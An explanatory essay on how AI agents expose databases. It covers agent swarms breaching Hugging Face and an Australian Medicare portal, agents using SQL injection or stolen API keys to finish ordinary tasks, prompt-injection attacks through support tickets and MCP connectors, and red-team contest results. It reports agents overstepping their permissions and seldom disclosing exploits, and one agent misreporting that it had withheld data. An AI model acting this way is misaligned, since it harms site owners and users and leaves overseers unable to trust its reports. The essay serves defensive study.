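OpenAI says that by the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They had the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and had started a program with high privileges in another.

The two companies' accounts differ slightly on how the agents got in. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described two ways a dataset could run code on its servers. In its later reconstruction, OpenAI said that the first malicious dataset returned files without running any commands. Hugging Face wrote its disclosure within days, before it knew who was responsible, so it may have revised the details since. It was also the first to explain the attack at length, publishing a detailed timeline in late July when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points, as Forlini (2026)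 pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The confirmed data loss is small for an attacker with that much control. OpenAI says the agents downloaded four private code repositories and accessed production credentials and limited internal data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. Neither company has said how much data the agents could have read with administrator access, which would be the figure comparable to CodeWall's headline numbers.

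Unlike the organisations in Anthropic's incidents, Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the model connected the signals that revealed the attack. Investigators then had to read a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

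METR investigated this incident on site at OpenAI. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days there without payment. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had never authorised, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can test more paths than people can, and replace a failed path faster. Willison goes further, concluding that the best models, without safeguards, will find any exploit that exists. The incident doesn't establish this broader claim, since hundreds of agents took part and OpenAI says that many of their other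 attempts failed.

Sharing findings made up for many of those failures. The agent that found the 14 user credentials posted them on the message board. Agents in other runs reproduced the trick for reading the server's files and posted the production credential it revealed. An agent in a separate run then reused that credential. Retrying helps most when progress carries over, as in the earlier five-step example. The message board let hundreds of agents build on one another's progress, so no single agent had to complete the whole chain.

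## Agents that exploit a flaw to finish an ordinary task

In the previous incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the agents to break into something, but not into the organisations they attacked. Other agents have exploited flaws while looking up statistics or doing office work, without being asked to attack anything. A company's own assistant can therefore attack someone's database even if the company never commissions a security test.

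### A broken page and a helpful error

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for the price of a teapot that the toy shop sold last year. The assistant opens the shop's teapot page, which fails because a programmer removed a column from the product table and forgot to update the query. The server returns an error meant for programmers:

```
Error: column "colour" does not exist
SELECT name, price, colour FROM products
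WHERE category = 'teapots' AND status = 'public'
```

The message shows why the page will fail every time. It also contains the word "teapots", which the assistant has just seen in the page's address, so the shop is probably copying part of the address into the command. The last condition suggests that the shop hides some of its products. The assistant could tell the customer that the page is broken, or it could write an address that changes the command, gets around the missing column and returns the hidden teapot.

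The second option may closely resemble debugging to a language model, because coding agents spend much of their time reading error messages and changing things until the program works. Doing the same to a stranger's server is SQL injection. It is wrong because the agent lacks permission, but there is nothing about permission in the error or the customer's request.

Training can make this worse if developers reward an agent for correct answers without checking how it got them. An agent that injects a command then scores higher than one that reports a broken page. Similarly, Anthropic's one likely explanation for Mythos 5's recklessness was that the released version had not practised accepting failure on impossible tasks.

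The agent doesn't need hacking tools either. A tool that fetches web pages can be enough, because the agent chooses which address to fetch, and the address can include text that ends up in a database command.

### Truffle Security's 30 mock companies

Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, built an experiment in which an agent could exploit a flaw to finish an ordinary task. Its *LLM Safety Tests* describes 30 mock websites modelled on large companies, including Amazon, Boeing and Goldman Sachs. The agent's task was to find a particular article, and its only tool fetched web pages.

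Each site had the same problem as the toy shop. The server added part of the page's address to a SQL query that referred to a column that didn't exist, so the page always failed. The error message showed the full query and some of the surrounding source code. The article was in the database but marked as hidden, so no link on the site led to it. An agent could retrieve it only by SQL injection.

Truffle Security ran the test 30 times per site on each of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 1,800 runs in total. It counted a run as an exploit if the agent's answer contained a made-up document number that appeared only in the hidden article. The number is good evidence of success because an agent could hardly guess it. This method would miss runs in which the agent tried an injection and failed, or read the article but left the number out of its summary.

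Contra's *Protect Your Website*, a post about the security of websites built with AI, cites a figure of 70% across the 1,800 runs. If that is the share of runs with a successful exploit, there were about 1,260 such runs. The figure is second-hand, and it combines the two models, so it doesn't show whether Opus exploited the flaw more often than Sonnet.

Even an accurate rate would apply only to an unusual situation, in which the agent had no legitimate way to succeed and the error gave it nearly everything it needed for the attack. Many public websites hide such details from visitors. But according to CodeWall, McKinsey's Lilli and Bain's Pyxis both returned revealing database errors, so this does happen outside the laboratory.

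The 30 sites also had the same kind of flaw, so the 1,800 tests give a precise estimate of how these two models respond to it, but much less evidence about other kinds. (Truffle Security also built an interactive test for several of those, including secrets left in code.) Testing a version of the sites with an uninformative error page would have helped to show how much the leaked query mattered.

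An agent might reasonably assume that the company had published the article the user asked for and that only a broken page prevented access to it. That would make the injection less like stealing a secret, but it would still be an attack on the company's server. In Truffle Security's sample record, the agent requested a page at the address of Amazon's real news site, and the mock site evidently responded instead. The agent therefore had little reason to think it had permission to test the site.

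To see how a high rate in such a test could fit with rare incidents in ordinary use, suppose a company's assistants handle 10,000 web searches a day. In 1% of them, the agent can't find a legitimate way to get the answer, and in 2% of those failures it sees an exploitable flaw. If it exploits half of these flaws, the company's assistants attack one website a day:

```
10,000 x 0.01 x 0.02 x 0.5 = 1
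```

These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the middle two. Truffle Security's experiment addresses only the last one. Its code is public, so other researchers can rerun it with a different model or request.

### A gym booking

A real incident drew attention in August 2026 after the Australian software developer Andrew Bird asked his personal assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, to make a booking. The security company Aikido then built an imitation gym-booking application with two flaws based on reports of the incident. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in nine of ten tests.

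Ten tests are too few for a reliable rate, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The tests do show that the behaviour isn't limited to mock news sites with a broken page. The conversations averaged 113 messages and tool calls, so the assistant had plenty of chances to run into the flaw.

### Business tasks that the agent lacked permission to do

A larger benchmark tested newer models on business software. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Exploited Software Vulnerabilities in Up to 64% of Tested Instances* reports on a joint study by ACTAVA, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Recursive Superintelligence. The researchers gave seven agents 157 tasks in 35 open-source applications, including ones for medical records, customer management, finance and legal compliance. The tasks were ordinary, but the agents lacked the permissions to complete them.

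Suppose the toy shop's customer-service assistant may approve refunds of up to £50, and an employee asks it to refund £80. The refund page gives the assistant no button for this, but the endpoint behind the page never checks the limit, so the assistant can send the request directly and the customer gets the money. The assistant should instead tell the employee that a manager has to approve the refund.

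The researchers used TLA+, a language for writing exact rules about how a system may behave, to decide whether an agent had exploited a flaw. For the toy shop, one rule might forbid refunds above £50 without a manager's approval. A program then checks the agent's behaviour against the rules, without relying on the agent's own account or another language model's opinion. This is an advantage because agents often misreport their success. However, the results are only as good as the rules, and the check can't establish what the agent intended.

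Every agent exploited a flaw in at least some tests:

| Agent | Share of tests in which it exploited a flaw |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue/Codex | 64% (highest) |
| GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20% (lowest) |

The researchers counted 392 runs with an exploit in total. If each agent attempted each task once, there were 1,099 runs, and about 36% of them had an exploit. The four agents missing from the table would then average about 30%, so the headline figure of 64% isn't typical.

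The agents acknowledged using a security flaw in only six of their 392 final answers to the user (1.5%). In 98 runs the agent seemed to recognise that it had exploited a flaw, but it disclosed this in only one. The other five disclosures must have come from runs in which the researchers saw no such recognition, so their method probably missed some cases.

Judging disclosure by the final answer seems fair, since users often read nothing else. The low disclosure rate doesn't prove that agents were hiding anything. In most of the exploit runs, the agent showed no sign of knowing it had done something it shouldn't, and an agent that thinks it has found an ordinary workaround may see nothing to report. Either way, the toy shop's employee sees that the refund went through, and the shop doesn't learn that its limit can be bypassed.

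When the researchers prompted agents to continue unfinished tasks, exploitation rose by an average of 44%. If this is a relative increase, an agent that exploited flaws 20% of the time would do so about 29% of the time. A user who types "keep going" probably only wants the agent to try harder, but an agent without the necessary permission can respond by looking for a flaw.

The GPT-based agents were also more likely to keep going, while the Claude agents more often stopped at preset limits. Part of the gap between their rates may therefore come from a difference in persistence rather than in respect for permissions. A patient user or a longer time limit might narrow the gap.

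### Searches for public statistics

In September 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce began reporting similar behaviour on real websites. The agents had sent their requests through public services that fetch web pages for users and keep a record, so outsiders could study what the agents had done. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW).

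The agents were looking for ordinary information and tried exploits only after normal requests had failed. The exploits they tried at the University of New Mexico included SQL injection and path traversal, in which a request for one file is written so that the server returns a different one. The agents made few such attempts on any of the three sites, and none appears to have worked. Cable and colleagues can't rule out successes, because the fetching service also allows private requests that don't appear in its public records.

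A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more targets, both government websites. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that publishes data on schools. At least one was a basic SQL injection attempt, which failed.

The data matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online. The question was which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial bullying or harassment in 2017–2018. Answering it takes only eight figures, two for each state.

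In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents tried odd values where the site expected a state's number, including zero, a negative number, nothing and two states at once. Cable and colleagues say the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that an agent wanted several states' figures from a single request. The injection would have done the same by making the query's condition true for every state.

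If so, the agent was trying to save time on data anyone could look up. But a successful injection could have reached everything the site's service account could read.

The other government target was Library and Archives Canada. Agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to its search service on 28 May and 9 June. Thirteen of these requests (1.4%) contained attacks, which apparently also failed.

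Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive tactics short of hacking on US government sites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and several states. They found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. The Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its services, and according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), US and Canadian officials reported no sign of compromise.

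### Linking the requests to OpenAI

A web request doesn't reliably identify the model behind it, so Transluce relied on indirect evidence. OpenAI had already confirmed that an earlier swarm of agents active on a public wiki was its own. The attempts on Data USA and AIHW shared targets, tactics and timing with that swarm.

At the Department of Education, more than 10,000 requests had a tag starting with "oai", and 99.6% of those fit the benchmark question. This is suggestive, but anyone can add a tag to a request, and only about 5% of the requests had one. The injection attempt that Cable and colleagues reproduce had no tag, although it asked for the same school year as the benchmark question.

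| Target | Date in 2026 | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | No sign of success | No direct link |
| Data USA | 28 May | No sign of success | Matches a swarm that OpenAI confirmed |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Apparently failed | Similar tactics; Transluce isn't confident |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Failed | "oai" tags on some requests |
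| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | Agent read non-public files | OpenAI confirmed it |
| AIHW, Australia | 20–21 June | No sign of success | Matches a swarm that OpenAI confirmed |

News reports were less careful about this. Transluce said it was not confident about the Canadian attempts, but Bot Mutiny extended that doubt to the American one. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, reported that researchers had linked some of the agents to OpenAI, which is closer to what Transluce wrote. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the American and Canadian findings.

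The match with a benchmark question suggests someone was training or evaluating the agents when they attacked these sites. Cable and colleagues suggest the agents may have learned the behaviour over several training runs. In November 2025, agents seem to have used the fetching service for simple lookups. By March 2026 they were finding ways around access limits, and by May they were attempting exploits. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with learning but doesn't prove it, and they are less sure that the November requests came from the same agents. More capable models could also have produced this progression.

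### The Medicare statistics portal

The attack on Australia's Medicare portal is the clearest case in which such an agent succeeded. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from AIHW and failed. Early on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal, which a government agency called Services Australia runs, and broke in. (The attempts on AIHW that Transluce found came a day or two later, so they were probably separate, though Transluce thinks they overlap with this incident.)

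In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. This sounds like some form of injection combined with missing authentication, but OpenAI's description isn't specific enough to be sure.

According to the email, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had read patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

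Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He said the data were aggregated medical statistics and included no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That fits OpenAI's account and the portal's purpose. But Marles also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to accept because an outsider had run instructions on the server and created a file there.

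The non-public data may have included unpublished statistics, or only the server's own program files and settings. OpenAI's statement that the model accessed no credentials is important because it isn't publicly known what else the server could have reached. A portal that holds only totals can't expose patients' records by itself, but if its settings had contained a password for another Medicare system, the consequences could have been much worse.

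Services Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia's staff first saw the email a day and a half after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. He said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records and had notified officials after discovering the activity. That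 reply is true but leaves out the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. A government taskforce is examining whether the agent's actions broke Australian law.

After researchers exposed its agents' activity on the public wiki, OpenAI had already said it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September.

### Other people's keys

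An agent looking for data can also get past a restriction by using someone else's API key, a string that a program sends with its requests to show whose account it is using. Many government data services give out keys for free, mainly to limit how many requests each user makes.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents that had queried FBI crime data had also requested a Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Through these requests, the agents wrote their FBI queries into the university's public visitor statistics, where one user's access key also appeared. A person quoted in the article said that almost anyone could get such a key and that some holders had guarded theirs poorly.

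This suggests the agents found an exposed key and reused it, but Fortune's report doesn't establish where the key came from. An operator could also have given it to them. OpenAI's agents did use exposed credentials in the attack on Hugging Face, but that was during a security test.

Stealing a key to public crime statistics does little harm, though the owner might run out of requests or be blamed for someone else's traffic. The danger is that an agent may treat a key to a company's customer database the same way, as something it found online that makes the task possible. The agents' carelessness also exposed the FBI key in a new place, Vanderbilt's statistics page, where any reader could copy it.

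## Agents with database access that obey hostile text

In the earlier cases, agents had to find a flaw before they could reach private data. A company's own assistant may not need to, because the company has already given it a database login. An outsider can then reach the data by writing text that the assistant will read and follow.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the toy shop's support assistant reads each new ticket, looks up the order and posts a reply that the customer can see. Any customer might write in, so the assistant's service account can read the whole customer table. An attacker submits a ticket that starts with a complaint about a cracked teapot and then, in the style of an internal memo, tells the assistant to include other customers' addresses in its reply. If the assistant obeys, it acts as a confused deputy, using the shop's permissions on the attacker's behalf. The database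 returns the addresses because the account is allowed to read those rows and the command is well formed.

Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too, as the shop's search page was when it ran an attacker's SQL under its own account. A parameterised query fixes that, but a language model has no equivalent because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the ticket as one run of text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

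Developers train models to prioritise an operator's instructions over text that arrives through a tool. But the model learns only a tendency to do this, whereas a database always keeps a parameterised value separate from the query.

In direct prompt injection, attackers send the hostile text to the agent themselves. In indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, they plant it in something the agent will read later, such as an email, a web page or a database record. The teapot ticket is an indirect injection if the assistant reads it while working for the shop's staff.

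### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. The toy shop's assistant has all three, because the attacker can read the data in its replies. A tool that fetches web pages could also send data out, because the agent can put data into the address it requests.

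The theft fails if any one of these is missing. An assistant that can read only the product table has nothing private to leak, and one that reads only what staff have written should never see the attacker's text. If only staff can see the assistant's output, the data stays inside the shop.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants to damage data needs just hostile text and an agent with permission to change that data.

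### The Supabase connector

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for software developers. Its connector lets AI agents use those databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to tools. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how an outsider could use a support ticket to get private data out through this connector. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, pointed out that the connector met all three conditions by itself.

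Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the access each user had in the demonstration. Row-level security, a set of rules about which database rows each user may see or change, limited the customer to creating a ticket and adding messages to it. The support employee could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. A developer used the coding assistant Cursor, which connected to the database under a service account that bypassed row-level security.

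The attacker hid instructions in a support ticket. When the developer asked Cursor for the latest tickets, the agent read those instructions with full access to the database. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), they told the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. The support employee couldn't open the private tables, so fooling that employee alone wouldn't have exposed them.

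Pomerium notes that the agent stayed within its database permissions. The attack also needed no software flaw. It was staged, so it shows what was possible with this arrangement of accounts, not that anyone lost data this way.

### A read-only connection that could write

A truly read-only connection would have blocked that leak, because the agent had to write the data into the ticket. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes a connection that was supposed to be read-only but wasn't.

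Its researchers simulated a software company with a support agent. The agent read tickets from a Postgres database and posted replies as comments that customers could see. The same database held a table of session tokens, API keys and other credentials, which the agent's service account could read and customers could not. The agent connected to the database through a widely used MCP connector, which was based on code Anthropic had published and was advertised as read-only.

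The connector enforced this with a transaction, a group of commands that the database handles as a unit. It opened a read-only transaction, then passed along whatever SQL the agent had written as one piece of text. Postgres accepts several commands at once, so the agent's text could end the read-only transaction and start an ordinary one that allowed writing.

This is much like the apostrophe in O'Reilly. The shop's search relied on a quotation mark to contain the shopper's text, and the connector relied on a transaction to contain the agent's SQL. In both cases, the text inside could end the quotation or transaction meant to contain it. The connector's database account must also have had permission to write, or escaping from the transaction would not have let the SQL change any data.

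The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker submitted a ticket that read like an internal procedure.
2. The agent opened it during its normal work.
3. It read every row of the credentials table, as its account allowed.
4. It used the connector's flaw to write those credentials into the ticket's comments.
5. The attacker opened the ticket and read them.

The agent completed the third and fourth steps with only two database calls. It could reach everything in the simulated database, and it read the credentials table and passed all of it to the attacker.

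TrendAI argues that neither weakness would have been enough alone. Outsiders couldn't send SQL to the connector, so they couldn't exploit its flaw themselves. They could get the agent to read the credentials, but they also needed it to write them somewhere visible. But the agent's normal job included posting comments, which a read-only connection shouldn't allow, so it presumably had some other way to post them. If so, hostile text might have made it publish the credentials that way, without the old flaw.

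TrendAI also claims that the flaw would not have been exploitable before AI agents existed. That's a strange comparison, because the connector exists to serve agents.

The connector's developers stopped supporting it in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog published the flaw in August. But the packaged version remained on Docker Hub, a site where programmers download ready-made software, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026. It had more than 100,000 downloads, although that doesn't show how many companies used it with private data.

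In another test, TrendAI gave a support agent ordinary write access and had a scheduled task start it with no person watching. A ticket led the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with Postgres's own encryption functions and a password the attacker had chosen. The agent then gave the ticket a priority, as it was supposed to. The attack needed no way to send data out, and on a real site, customers would have been unable to log in by email or reset their passwords.

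| | Supabase connector | Read-only connector | Encryption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | A developer's request for tickets | Routine support work | A scheduled task |
| Agent's access | Full, ignoring row-level security | Read everything; supposedly no writing | Read and write |
| Software flaw used | None | Escape from a read-only transaction | None |
| Result | Private data in a customer's ticket | Credentials in a ticket's comments | Encrypted email addresses |

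TrendAI sells security products and built its own targets. It needed seven versions of the ticket for the encryption test, which it ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It got the same result with Claude Code and a custom agent, but acknowledges that newer models may refuse particular wordings. These cases show how the attack works but give little idea of how often it would succeed.

### Chatbots that write SQL

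Researchers were studying this problem before most companies had agents. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined applications built with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. In these applications, a user asks a question in ordinary language, a model translates it into SQL, and the toolkit runs the query.

Suppose customer 1041 asks the toy shop's chatbot what they have ordered. The model writes this:

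```
SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE customer = 1041
```

If the customer persuades the model to show everyone's orders, it writes this instead:

```
SELECT item, price FROM orders
```

Both commands are valid SQL. A parameterised query could protect the customer number, but the model writes the whole command and can leave the condition out. The programmer may have told the model always to include it, but that is only an instruction, which the customer can try to get the model to ignore.

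The 2023 researchers called this prompt-to-SQL injection. They found that applications based on LangChain were highly susceptible to it, and they proposed four defences and tested them on a real application.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) groups the same attack with other old web flaws that outsiders can now reach through a model. In its SQL example, the chatbot's database account can open every table and run any kind of command, though the attacker is only a visitor to the website. The attacker can make the request in plain language, without knowing SQL.

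By 2025, agents had made the attack more flexible. In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker had no direct contact with the agent, which read from one place and then wrote to another. *Data Agents Under Attack* found that many analysts' agents share one powerful account, which makes the consequences worse.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest early measurement of how often hostile text works. The data came from a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with the UK AI Security Institute. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents had rules to follow and simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

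Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario. In one example, a user got an assistant to retrieve another patient's medical records.

Indirect attacks worked much better than direct ones:

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
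| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives 12.7% as the overall average success rate for attacks in the same set of results. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The percentages in the table must be calculated differently, perhaps by averaging over scenarios or leaving out some attempts. The roughly fivefold gap between indirect and direct attacks is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves.

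The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten. These attacks had all already worked on at least one model, so a typical attacker might need more than ten tries.

### Newer models and more persistent attackers

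Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, all with indirect attacks. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also give a final answer that showed no sign of it. In the toy shop example, a successful attack would make the assistant leak the addresses and then tell staff only that it had answered a ticket about a teapot.

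Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At an average success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sent 200 hostile tickets might expect one to work. But success varied widely between scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, despite about 12,000 attempts. In the other 24, hundreds more attempts might also have failed. Attackers in the contest also had an advantage because they could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the rates an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

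Attacks that succeeded against the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were the most effective against other models. The researchers kept 44 of these attacks, which worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks they kept from those against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Further rounds followed in 2026, most recently in August. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that by the autumn, recent Gemini models and some Claude models were falling for less than 1% of attacks carried over from the contests. They then tested whether an automated attacker could do better, giving 16 cooperating agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios.

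Some of the same models appear in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of the open-weight model Beam. Reflection tested every model with a single fixed message hidden in something the agent read.

| Model | One fixed message | Up to 320 adapted tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 90% |
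| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 34% |

The left column gives the share of 949 runs in which the message worked, while the right column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked. The attackers' goals also differed, since Reflection's wanted something harmful, such as forwarding a security code, and DeepMind's wanted a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model might follow a harmless instruction and still refuse to send out a table of passwords. DeepMind also switched off the extra filters that normally protect Gemini. Even so, a score near zero against one fixed message is weak evidence of how a model will handle an attacker who keeps adapting.

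Adapting helps only if the attacker is capable enough. Within 150 tries, attacking agents that used Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against the same model in 13% of scenarios, while those that used Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in none. A real outsider would also find it harder to adapt, because DeepMind's attacking agents received a score after each try showing how close they had come. Someone sending tickets to the toy shop might see only an ordinary reply, and staff might notice hundreds of strange tickets.

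In the same test, Beam obeyed the fixed message in 3.1% of runs. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Reflection reports that a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

Other 2026 tests gave results between these extremes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports that 5.6% of 14,560 attacks on DeepSeek's agent software fully succeeded and that the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. A second method of judging the same runs gave almost the same rate of full success (5.3%) but more than three times as many partial successes. *INFUSE* (2026) found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised across a mix of older and newer models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was only 8.4%, but the share of its ordinary work that it completed fell from 75% to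 53% when hostile text was present, which shows that an attacker can disrupt an assistant without controlling it.

An attack's success can depend as much on the scenario as on the model. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a baseline attacker made 50 attempts at each of 21 scenarios, six of them about leaking data, against the same small model. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never succeeded in three others. A company would learn more about its own risk from testing its own agent than from any published average.

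These rates don't measure how much data is at risk. A contest usually counts one forbidden action as a success, whether it exposes one record or a whole table.

### Leaks with no attacker

Agents can also leak data when nobody has tried to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. The files and databases contained both information the agents needed and information they should not pass on.

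The institutes tested three unnamed models ten times on each job. Each institute built its own version of the tests, and there were 720 runs in total. Another model judged every run against separate lists of criteria for doing the job correctly and for handling data safely.

Agents met about 88% of the applicable safety criteria, but a typical job had around five. With an 88% chance of meeting each, an agent would meet all five only about 53% of the time. In practice, 58% of runs were fully safe. Only 27% of completed runs were both fully safe and fully correct.

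Agents were generally good at recognising passwords and API keys as sensitive, but had more trouble when the right decision depended on who would see the information. In one delivery job, a simulated customer pressed them for supplier details that the company wanted to keep private. Across the Singapore institute's runs of this job, two of the three models always met the customer's legitimate needs but never handled the data fully safely.

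An agent handling a refund correctly reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating. It then included the rating in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed it. A monitor that checked only the agent's reasoning or its report would have missed the leak.

The agent has to judge which facts each recipient may see, and it can get this wrong while following only its owner's instructions. No outsider planted instructions in these failures, so they don't involve a confused deputy in the usual sense. The pushy customer comes closest to an attacker, but asked openly for information, and the agent could have refused. A filter for hostile text would find nothing in most of these jobs.

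The amounts of data were small compared with a stolen table of credentials. The results are approximate because scores differed between the two institutes even on the same jobs, and the model playing the user sometimes invented facts. People checked a 10% sample of the runs.

Even a small leak can give an outside attacker a starting point. In one task, agents had to copy settings from a private code repository to a public one while leaving out deployment tokens, server addresses and other secrets. No model handled the data fully safely in more than 10% of its runs. The safety criteria covered several kinds of information, so an unsafe run didn't necessarily publish a working credential. But if a run did publish one, an outsider could log in with it, as CodeWall's agent did with the password in Bain's public JavaScript.

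## Closing the flaws and limiting what a database gives up

Most of the flaws behind these exposures have well-known fixes. A company with hundreds of endpoints will still miss a few, so it also needs to limit how much data each remaining flaw can expose.

### Endpoints that refuse strangers

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, misconfiguration second and injection fifth, drawing on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of those applications had an access control weakness. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly cover what automated tools can test. These tools can't easily detect when one user can fetch another user's records, so broken object access is probably more common than the figure suggests.

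Cornucopia's *Broken Access Controls* repeats OWASP's advice to deny every request except those for public resources, and to write the access check once and reuse it. Suppose the toy shop has 200 endpoints. If its programmers have to add a login check to each one and forget two, those two are open to everyone, and nobody notices because both work. If the application instead refuses every request unless a programmer has marked the endpoint as public, and they forget to mark two, customers can't open those pages and someone complains.

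A default like this would probably have kept CodeWall's agent out of McKinsey's and BCG's systems. It wouldn't have helped at Bain, where the agent logged in with a working password. It also doesn't stop a logged-in customer from requesting another customer's invoice, so the endpoint has to check who owns the record.

### Fixed names and uninformative errors

Parameterised queries protect values but not the names of tables and columns. OWASP recommends that names come from the program's own code. If a request has to choose a column, the code can look up the choice in a fixed list:

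```
columns = { "text": "search_text", "dept": "department" }
column  = columns[name_from_request]     # refuse any other name
```

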